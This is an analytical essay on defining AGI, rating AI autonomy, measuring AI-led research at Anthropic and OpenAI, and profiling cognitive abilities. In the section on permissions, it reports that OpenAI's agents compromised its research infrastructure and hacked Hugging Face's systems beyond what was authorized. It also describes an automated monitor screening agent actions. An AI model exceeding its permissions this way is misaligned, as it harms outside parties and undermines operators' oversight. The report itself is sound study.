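In 2025 Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that AGI should not be the field's goal. The problems described above give that position considerable support. Different people place AGI anywhere from Level 1 to Level 4, so a laboratory can't use it to decide what to build next, and companies can announce success when it suits them. Any list of tasks also reflects somebody's view of which human abilities are worth having, and calling the total "general intelligence" makes that value judgment look like an empirical finding.

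Morris and colleagues would reply to critics that the idea of human-level artificial intelligence is too well established to ignore. They trace it back to the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and point out that people already use it to set goals, make predictions and discuss extreme risks. They think it is better to define the stages carefully than to leave everyone to use their own definition. Their framework partly satisfies critics because it has no single endpoint.

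The disagreement over the term AGI is partly about who needs it. Aguilera Briones notes that research on how AI systems behave, and on the risks they pose, can proceed without it. A contract or regulation that takes effect when AGI arrives does need the term, because someone has to decide whether AGI has arrived. Its drafters could still avoid the term by setting a more specific condition, such as that a system match the median licensed practitioner on 80% of a published list of tasks, in tests run by an independent body. Lawyers would still argue about the list, but they would have a common text to refer to.

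## Levels of autonomy

*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without human direction or approval in a given use, and it is separate from capability. An AI system that matches the median licensed practitioner may still act only when asked, and a person may still check everything it produces. For example, a hospital could use a very strong model only to suggest diagnoses for doctors to accept or reject. A thermostat can do very little, yet it runs a building's heating for years without anyone approving its adjustments.

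People easily confuse autonomy with capability because companies usually wait until a system is good at a job before letting it work unsupervised. But the right amount of autonomy also depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake on 2% of its tasks, and a human check costs $5 per task. If the assistant sorts email and each mistake costs $50, unchecked work loses an average of $1 per task, so checking isn't worth the money. If it pays invoices and each mistake costs $10,000, the average loss is $200 per task, so a check that catches most mistakes is well worth $5. The assistant should therefore have more autonomy when sorting email than when paying invoices, even though its error rate is the same.

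### The autonomy scale in *Levels of AGI*

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a scale of its own, outside their matrix of performance and generality. Each level describes a way for people and AI to divide the work. The last column gives the capability at which they think that arrangement is likely to succeed:

| Level | Who does what | Example | Capability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | a person does everything | sketching with a pencil | none |
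| 1: Tool | a person controls the task and automates routine parts | checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | summarizing documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | a person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI drives the work, and a person gives feedback or does sub-tasks | scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert AGI |
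| 5: Agent | AI acts fully autonomously | a personal assistant that runs by itself (none in 2023) | Virtuoso AGI (the level renamed "Exceptional" in 2025) or superintelligence |

"Levels of AGI" says that gains in capability "unlock" higher levels of autonomy, meaning that people can successfully use a system at those levels but don't have to. The paper gives the example of a future in which cars can drive themselves anywhere. People might still want an ordinary car to teach a new driver, to hold a driving test, for fun, or because extreme weather has made the sensors unreliable.

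A narrow system generally needs a higher performance level than a general one to unlock the same autonomy. For instance, a narrow system probably has to be Expert to serve as a consultant. An Emerging AGI can already serve as one because it may do a few tasks at a higher level, and people can consult it about those.

Morris and colleagues also think that levels 3 to 5 may only work well if a system asks for help when it needs it. This can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. If one assistant gets 90 of 100 tasks right and flags nine of its ten failures for a person to check, it leaves one hidden error. An assistant that gets 92 right but flags nothing leaves eight, so the first is safer to leave unsupervised even though it is less accurate.

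The claim about unlocking is convincing for autonomy that goes *well*, but less so as a claim about what people will do, since nothing prevents someone from running a weak program unattended. Level 5 also implicitly requires that the system act as people intend without continuous oversight and consult them when appropriate. An unsupervised agent that deletes the wrong database therefore arguably doesn't belong at Level 5, although nobody was controlling it. Anyone assessing risk would want a label for that situation.

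### The comparison with driving

The idea of numbered levels comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers, which defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 1 a single automated system assists. Level 2 combines several automated functions, but the driver has to stay engaged. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under specified conditions, and a Level 5 car never needs one.

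This works well for cars because driving is one job. Engineers can list its functions, and "all conditions" has a fairly clear meaning. Nobody has a similar list for a general assistant, which might book a flight and then edit a contract. Its autonomy can also change between tasks because the user decides each time how much to delegate, whereas manufacturers largely fix a car's level when they design it.

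It can also be harder for a human to take over from a research agent than from a self-driving car. A driver who looks up can see the road and brake, although even that takes time. After a research agent has worked for six hours, a person may need another hour to work out what it did, and an error in its data might go unnoticed for weeks. A rule that a human must be "ready to take control" therefore provides much less safety in research than on the road.

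Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels to AI agents but change the middle of the scale. Their level A.3 describes a system that does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions, whereas a Level 3 car makes critical decisions itself as long as conditions allow. The shared number could easily mislead a regulator who knows the driving scale.

### Agent profiles

Autonomy is one of four dimensions on which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile AI agents. They define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The levels run from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight.

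*Efficacy* is how far an agent can perceive and change its environment. An agent that can only observe gets E.0. The grade for other agents depends on their impact, which can be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and on their environment, which can be simulated, mediated or physical. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world through people who read or act on its output, while in a physical one it acts on objects directly. An agent with constrained impact on a simulation gets E.1, and the grade goes up by one for each step along either scale. Comprehensive impact on a physical environment therefore gets E.5, while constrained impact on a physical environment and comprehensive impact on a simulation both get E.3.

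*Goal complexity* rises from pursuing a single goal directly (GC.1), through breaking goals into subgoals (GC.3), to generating one's own goals and interpreting vague instructions (GC.5). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating it by comparing the length of the plans an agent can carry out with the length of the plans people need for similar tasks. *Generality* rises from one speciality (G.1), through a family of related tasks (G.2) and several different domains (G.3), to all human cognitive tasks (G.5).

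Their profiles of ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot, and a Waymo self-driving car differ on every dimension:

| Dimension | ChatGPT-3.5 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.2: writes answers by itself, but people start each task and verify the output | A.4: drives without human control, with remote help in unusual cases |
| Efficacy | E.2: influences the world through its readers | E.4: moves through traffic, with effects that nobody can simply reset |
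| Goal complexity | GC.3: handles complicated requests, but struggles to divide the hardest into subtasks | GC.4: balances safety, speed, comfort and traffic rules |
| Generality | G.3: does language tasks in several domains | G.2: does the related tasks that driving involves |

The car has more autonomy but less generality. That is hard to represent on a single scale from chatbot to agent to AGI, which is a good reason to keep the two dimensions separate.

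The ratings are still rough. AlphaGo gets A.3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems, even though it chooses every move unaided. A Waymo gets A.4, although people also have to tell it where to go and maintain it. The efficacy scale has a more serious gap, because an agent that works entirely online doesn't fit any of its three environments well. Such an agent can transfer money or delete files without a human intermediary, but it doesn't handle physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools an E.3, partly because it can act through other software.

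They also stress that adding a web browser, a memory or access to a company's systems can raise several grades at once, even if the model stays the same, so a profile needs updating whenever the set-up changes.

### One agent, several ratings

Researchers don't agree on what an agent is, and this affects what they mean by autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, treats autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, separate from learning, goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and consistency over time. It also compares company definitions. OpenAI's emphasizes completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and choice of tools. A fixed script that issues refunds overnight could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. A model that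 plans its own searches but waits for permission to run each one fits Anthropic's better.

Published scales can give the same system different levels of autonomy. For example, a coding agent might receive a one-line request, work alone for six hours, and submit a finished program to an engineer for approval. On Morris and colleagues' scale, it could be an Expert (Level 4), because it drives the work, or a Consultant (Level 2), because it acts only when someone calls on it. It would probably be A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because a person makes the critical decision. It would score high on the autonomy axis of Chojecki's AAI scale, which measures how many actions a system takes in a row without human intervention.

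If the engineer stops reviewing the program and lets the agent publish it, the agent's autonomy rises sharply on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because a person no longer decides whether to publish. It hardly changes on Chojecki's scale, because the agent was already taking hundreds of actions without interruption before the engineer's review. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is more useful to someone worried about unreviewed software, while Chojecki's is better for finding out how long the agent can work without getting stuck.

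### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Most of these scales produce one-off ratings. Anthropic has tried to track autonomy over time within the company, using a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. The index estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs at each of six levels.

The levels come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divided the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rated how far current AI automates each task:

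| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0: Not used | adds nothing |
| 1: Marginal | is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
| 2: Assists | speeds up parts, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3: Collaborates | does large chunks under close direction |
| 4: Leads | completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
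| 5: Autonomous | does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index by examining Slack messages and other internal work records. Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" or "leads" level, so roughly 64% was at "collaborates". No area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

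Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. This is a weakness because the difference between "collaborates" and "leads" depends on whether human direction was close or high-level, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the same scale "quite subjective". So much work is just below the headline threshold that if a more generous rater moved a tenth of the "collaborates" work up one level, the headline figure would rise by about six points.

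A steady bias would distort the August figure but leave most of the increase intact. Only a change in the rater's standards, or in how employees describe their work on Slack, could create a false trend. Even then, an error of six or ten points would not explain a rise of more than 25. People could measure the error by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings.

A rise in the share is harder to interpret. Suppose a company's staff do 100 units of work, and agents then take on 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done. Agents now lead 35 of 135 units, or 26%, although the staff haven't handed over any of their old work. The share also depends on whether it is measured in tasks or hours. If Claude leads three one-hour tasks and people lead seven ten-hour tasks, Claude's share is 30% of the tasks but only about 4% of the hours.

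Outsiders have little chance of checking such choices. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Bloomberg's Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. This would help if the evaluators could rate the work themselves.

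The August figure seems to be the latest value of the index, but an outside review by METR followed in November. METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

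Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's researchers were using the models mainly as assistants, and that progress didn't yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. This is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work, since a person still supervises and approves at that level, but it suggests that "leads" overstates Claude's role. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's report, so readers have to take more on trust than usual.

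### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set itself a goal rather than an index: to build an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached this goal. The definition is mostly about capability, because the system must do difficult work but a person can choose the task and direct it.

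The same post has better evidence about autonomy. OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July, and grouped them by how long a person would need to do them. It measured success only where it could establish the outcome. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 80% of the tasks in that group, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% without intervention.

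Counting interventions is a sensible way to measure autonomy, but the count needs careful interpretation. An interruption to rescue a failing agent is much stronger evidence that it needed help than an interruption to mention a preference. Zero interventions could also mean that nobody was watching. The figure covers tasks of less than a day, while the intern's definition includes tasks of several days. OpenAI says the need for steering grows with complexity, so longer tasks probably involve more of it.

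The figures from the two companies can't show whose models are more autonomous. A task with one or two human corrections counts toward OpenAI's intervention rate, but Anthropic could still rate it as work that Claude "leads". OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to classify what its agents produced, and found that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text. This may be partly because a decision takes fewer words than a program. If a laboratory applied Epoch AI's levels to each category separately, it could show whether agents were leading decisions or only coding.

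Running time is a poorer measure of autonomy, because a person who starts ten agents instead of one can multiply the hours without any of the agents needing less attention. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents at Anthropic were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them, but that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

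### The system or its permissions?

These measures differ partly because they attribute autonomy to different things. If autonomy is a property of the system, it is a kind of capability, and testers should measure it by removing human help and seeing how far the system gets. Such tests, which include time horizon measurements, allow fair comparisons between models, but they can't show how much freedom customers actually give a model.

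If a system's autonomy depends on what it is permitted to do, we can assess it by checking the settings for which actions need approval, which accounts the system can use, and how much it may spend. A January report on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026) comes close to this view. It measures "the degree of autonomy afforded to Claude" by having Claude answer questions about anonymized transcripts. On this view, a thermostat can be more autonomous than the best language model. This correctly describes how people use the two systems, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust either one with more permissions.

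A system can also exceed its permissions. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and Ghaffary reports that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with more restrictions. An audit of permissions alone would have underestimated the agents' autonomy, because they acted well beyond what OpenAI had authorized.

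Autonomy is best treated as a property of a system in a particular use, and evaluators should measure it from records of that use. They need the other two measurements to interpret the result. If people approve every action of an agent that could work alone for a day, the company may be careful or may be wasting effort. A company has probably given an agent too much autonomy if the agent usually fails after an hour and nobody checks it until evening.

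Even with good records, an agent's measured level of autonomy depends on whether oversight by another AI system counts as external control. Mint reports that all the actions of agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform pass through an automated monitor before they take effect. In August, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow external control to come from another AI system, so the monitor limits the agents' autonomy under their definition. If only human direction and approval count, the agents act with almost no external control.

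## Profiles of cognitive abilities

How much autonomy a system should have depends partly on which abilities it lacks, which a single level doesn't show. An agent that reasons well but forgets earlier instructions needs different supervision from one that remembers them but reasons badly. Both might be rated "Competent" on DeepMind's 2023 matrix. Their *capability profiles*, with a separate score for each domain, would let an engineer tell them apart.

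A profile of abilities is more informative for AI systems than for people, because a person who does well on one kind of mental test usually does well on the others. AI systems are much less even. A Google DeepMind model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, yet Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) notes that such models still made mistakes on elementary mathematics. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence".

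In November 2026, DeepMind launched *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 simple, everyday prompts for testing how reliable language models are (Kelly, 2026). Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains that the aim is to see whether a model gets the questions right every time and not just once. An average score hides that difference. Suppose two models both average 90%. One always gets the same 90 questions out of 100 right, while the other has a 90% chance on every question. If passing a question requires five correct answers in a row, the first model still scores 90%, but the second scores only about 59% (0.9 to the power of 5).

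A model that gets a simple question wrong may have misread it, lacked a fact, or lost track halfway through, and the wrong answer alone doesn't reveal which. Psychologists have spent a century designing tests that distinguish such causes in people, and AI researchers have begun to adapt them.

### Ten domains from a theory of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper bases its choice of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, an account of human intelligence.

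The theory comes from *factor analysis*, in which researchers give many tests to a large group of people and look for clusters of tests on which the same people do well. If people who are good at number puzzles also tend to be good at shape puzzles, but not especially good at vocabulary, the two kinds of puzzle probably share an ability that vocabulary tests use less. A century of such studies produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this hierarchy.

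One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares with the domains in *A Definition of AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities and senses such as touch, because they wanted to measure a system's mind and not its motors or sensors. They arranged the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each:

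| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | everything from recognizing letters to writing clear prose | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving problems that habit and memory can't solve | 0 | 7 |
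| Working memory | holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | learning from recent experience and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | understanding and producing speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
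| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities that are scored separately. In reasoning, for example, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and inferring what other people believe. It earned 2 of the 4 points for induction and none for adaptation, which covers tasks like the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In that test, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, which they must infer from being told "right" or "wrong".

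Of the 30-point rise from 27% to 57%, 12 points come from sight and hearing: 4 for visual processing, 6 for auditory processing, and 2 for holding images and mixed material in working memory. GPT-4 had scored zero on all of these. The other 18 points come from knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning. Someone interested only in written office work might reasonably ignore the 12 points from sight and hearing.

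Long-term memory storage didn't improve. The tests include asking a system to summarize the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before, or to use a format that colleagues agreed on earlier in the week. GPT-5's profile combines excellent mathematical ability with an inability to recall any conversation from the previous day.

### How firm is the 57%?

*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks and gives examples but isn't a fixed dataset, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the answers. It also leaves more to the grader's judgment, so two people who differ by one point on each of five narrow abilities could publish totals five points apart. Aguilera Briones points out that although the underlying theory is fixed, people have to decide how to adapt human tests to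 machines, what memory a system may use, and how to weight and combine the domains.

The choice of weights can change the total even when people agree on the scores. The version of CHC theory with 16 abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues, like some later versions of the theory, separate them. If they were one domain, scored as the average of the two, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 61%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 28%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth, but they accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

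A score of 100% is also harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because it represents somebody who has mastered every domain. The tests are in English, and the knowledge questions include a good deal of American and European history.

In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' project still gave scores for only two models, GPT-4 and the year-old GPT-5.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

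Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind think earlier frameworks, including the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, miss part of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from March 2026, divides cognition into ten *faculties*. Eight are basic:

- **Perception:** taking in and processing information from the environment
- **Generation:** producing text, speech, movements or computer actions
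- **Attention:** focusing on what matters
- **Learning:** gaining new knowledge and skills
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions
- **Metacognition:** knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking

The last two faculties, *problem solving* and *social cognition*, combine the others. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate domain for social ability, but test parts of it under knowledge, vision and reasoning. They have a domain for speed, which DeepMind leaves off its list because speed depends partly on hardware and networks. DeepMind still wants testers to record response times for every faculty.

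DeepMind's protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target particular abilities, vary in format and difficulty for humans, and stay private so that no model can train on them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. In the third, testers calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

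The proposed sample is a demographically representative group of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. This group is broader than the skilled adults used in DeepMind's 2023 levels, so a system can rank much higher on a profile than it would among specialists.

DeepMind describes a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people would score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities are correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be only about 9%. A system could therefore fall short of this profile and still be as capable overall as a typical adult.

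*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* identifies three main sources of uncertainty in the scores:

1. **Task quality.** A badly worded prompt, or a set of tasks that are too alike, can distort the result.
2. **Construct validity.** A test of attention might really measure reading, or a model might have seen the answers.
3. **Randomness.** The same system can give very different answers to the same task on different attempts.

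Repeating a test mainly reduces random error in the score. A system that succeeds on 80% of 100 independent attempts has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and 400 attempts would halve that. More attempts don't help if a test meant to measure attention actually measures reading.

DeepMind also had too few good tests to carry out its own protocol. It reported large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better benchmarks for other abilities were public, so models might have been trained on them. The three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems.

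### The contest to fill the gaps

To get more tests, DeepMind ran a contest with Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The contest covered the four areas with large gaps, plus executive functions. According to @IT's *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026), it accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April, with results due on 1 June.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), a contestant's account, describes an entry for executive functions that tests planning through staff rotas. A program generates scheduling problems with between 105 and 3,360 slots to fill and works out the best possible answer, so each model gets a score from 0 to 100 for how close it came. These were the top four:

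| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

Using several problem sizes was a good decision because the small problems hardly separate the top three models and the large ones change the order. Claude Opus 4.6 comes fourth on average but second on the largest rotas, so even a single ability can have an uneven profile. The scores compare models with a perfect rota, not with people, so they can't show where a model falls in the human range. They also cover only one kind of planning, which is one part of one faculty.

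There is little evidence about the winners. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece, reports that the results came out on 1 June, with four grand prizes of $25,000. One went to GAUGE, a benchmark by Eros GenAI that measures whether models recognize their own uncertainty. The piece also repeats a complaint from the forum Hacker News that AI had written another winning entry. That complaint doesn't establish that the entry was bad, however many people agreed with it. A better check of the entry would be whether models that score badly on it also score badly on other tests of the same faculty.

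The most complete published profile of a real model is still the one that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a full ten-faculty profile of any real system by late November 2026. A set of winning tests is not itself a profile, and Humanity's First Exam wasn't designed to provide one.

### Does a notebook count as memory?

GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage depends on a judgement that workarounds don't count as memory. A model can seem to remember a long project if the software puts all the earlier material into its *context window*, the text it can take in at once. It can also avoid inventing facts by searching a database before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover a weakness. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention,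 and fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. They also argue that searching a database doesn't replace a memory that keeps changing with experience.

DeepMind's researchers instead want to judge what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, and to test the whole system with its built-in tools. People also rely on notebooks and calendars, and a user who gets the right answer about last month's meeting may not care where the system stored the information.

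*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recognizes that access to tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its searching and not its memory. The paper suggests giving the people in the human sample the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the test a better measure of memory, because the people would be searching too.

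GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features than without them, so its result depends heavily on whether those features count as part of the system. DeepMind's approach would count them because they are built in. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably consider them a "contortion", a workaround that masks a weakness.

Testing could settle part of this disagreement. A session of a few hours can't show whether workarounds break down over weeks, but testers could teach a system something on the first day, give it unrelated work, and question it about the lesson after a month. A system that remembered the lesson as reliably as people do would have the ability for most practical purposes, whatever its mechanism.

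### Adding up a profile

A profile of ten scores is awkward to put in a headline, so people usually reduce it to one number. Take a system at the 95th percentile on nine faculties and the 5th on the tenth. Three common summaries give very different results:

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{9 \times 95 + 5}{10} = 86$$

$$\text{geometric mean} = \left(95^9 \times 5\right)^{1/10} \approx 71$$

$$\text{minimum} = 5$$

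The arithmetic mean measures how well the system places on average across separate tasks, if each task uses one faculty and every faculty comes up equally often. It suits a company that has varied small tasks and can give a person the ones the system does badly.

The minimum score measures the system's weakest faculty. It matters most when a job needs every faculty and no one can step in where the system is weak. A system with weak memory, for example, may do each day's work very well and still be unable to manage a month-long project.

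The geometric mean is a less natural measure of a profile's overall height, in which the same proportional improvement counts equally for every ability. Doubling the weakest score from 5 to 10 would raise the geometric mean from 71 to about 76, but the arithmetic mean only from 86 to 86.5. A point gained on a weak ability therefore raises the geometric mean more than a point gained on a strong one, though every ability still counts.

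Percentiles distort both means because they aren't evenly spaced. If ability follows a bell curve, the step from the 94th to the 99th percentile is about six times as large as the step from the 50th to the 55th. Converting the same ten scores to standard deviations, averaging them, and converting back puts the system at about the 91st percentile instead of the 86th, while the minimum stays at the 5th.

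That is an advantage, but the minimum is very sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system is truly at the 50th percentile on all ten faculties, and each measurement has a typical error of 5 points. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 42 on average, because at least one is likely to fall well below its true value by chance. Adding more faculties would lower it further.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one summary by combining many. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, he uses the generalized mean

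$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent $p$ sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean, as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more, and as $p$ falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati averages the results for all values from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (He used an earlier set of scores in which GPT-5's total was 58%.)

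A score of zero in any domain causes a problem, as it did for Chojecki's index. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and reports 16%, but that figure depends heavily on the number he chose. With the published 57% profile, one in a thousand gives a geometric mean of about 31%, one in a million gives 15%, and one in a billion gives 8%, though no test of GPT-5 could distinguish between these values.

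Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak support, since the same model would have scored higher on easier puzzles. His more useful calculation considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on memory instead of 0 and is otherwise identical. In the published profile, that change would raise the arithmetic mean by only 3 points, from 57% to 60%, but would raise the geometric mean from 0 to about 54%. A laboratory could add the same 3 points to the arithmetic mean by improving its model's musical ability and visual reasoning instead.

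Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total can mislead for the same reason. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile with the total. If space allows only two numbers, the mean and the minimum are probably best, because a large gap between them shows that at least one ability is far below the average.

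### Scoring tasks by what they demand

A profile shows how well a system reasons, but not how much reasoning a particular task requires. The ADeLe (annotated demand levels) scales describe tasks and systems in the same terms. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced them in 2025 in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each describing a scale of demands from 0 to an open-ended top level of 5 or more. Some cover abilities, such as attention, quantitative reasoning and modelling other minds. Others cover fields of knowledge, or features such as how unusual the task is. A language model, GPT-4o, then rated about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. A question about drug doses might need extensive scientific knowledge, moderate arithmetic and almost no social understanding. The researchers then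 compared the ratings with the results of 15 language models.

Researchers estimate a model's ability on one scale from how its success rate falls as the demand rises. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly at level 1 for quantitative reasoning, 85% at level 2, 60% at level 3, 40% at level 4 and 15% at level 5. Its success rate crosses 50% halfway between levels 3 and 4, so its ability is 3.5. Adding a thousand easy questions would raise the model's average score but leave the 3.5 almost unchanged. These results need careful interpretation, because questions that need difficult reasoning often need specialist knowledge too, and a model may fail them because it lacks that knowledge.

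The ratings are based on the content of the questions, whereas item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing, infers a question's difficulty from who answers it correctly. Testers can therefore rate a new task before any model has attempted it, and use the 18 ratings to predict whether a given model will succeed.

Microsoft, where some of the researchers worked, reported that these predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeeded, because if a model gets 80% of questions right, always predicting success will be 80% accurate. Stronger evidence is that the demand ratings predicted success better than methods based on the raw text of the questions, with the clearest advantage on tasks and benchmarks that the predictor hadn't seen.

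These were mostly questions with short answers, and the models are now old. Predicting the result of one question is also much easier than predicting the result of a week of work, in which an agent chooses its own steps and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Even so, ADeLe has successfully predicted results on new tasks, and neither of the ten-part frameworks has yet been tested in this way.

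### Do human categories fit machines?

All of these frameworks use categories from psychology, and there are strong practical reasons to do so. People designed most of the work they want AI to do around human abilities, so those abilities are sensible things to test. Comparing AI with people also requires tests that make sense for both.

The categories have also had some success in identifying models' weaknesses. Tests designed for human memory showed that GPT-5 couldn't retain what it learned from one day to the next. Hassabis independently identifies the same weakness, and Observer quotes him describing models as "kind of frozen" after release.

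Factor analysis describes how people differ, not how a mind works. If everyone had the same memory, the analysis would not identify memory as an ability, even though everyone would still depend on it. Language models differ from one another for other reasons, such as their training data and computing power, so their abilities may not form the same clusters as human abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which many capabilities of AI systems rose together with the computing power used in training. This pattern resembles the general factor in human intelligence, but it has a simpler explanation, which is that larger models are better at most things. It doesn't show that the remaining differences between systems fall into the same ten groups as human abilities.

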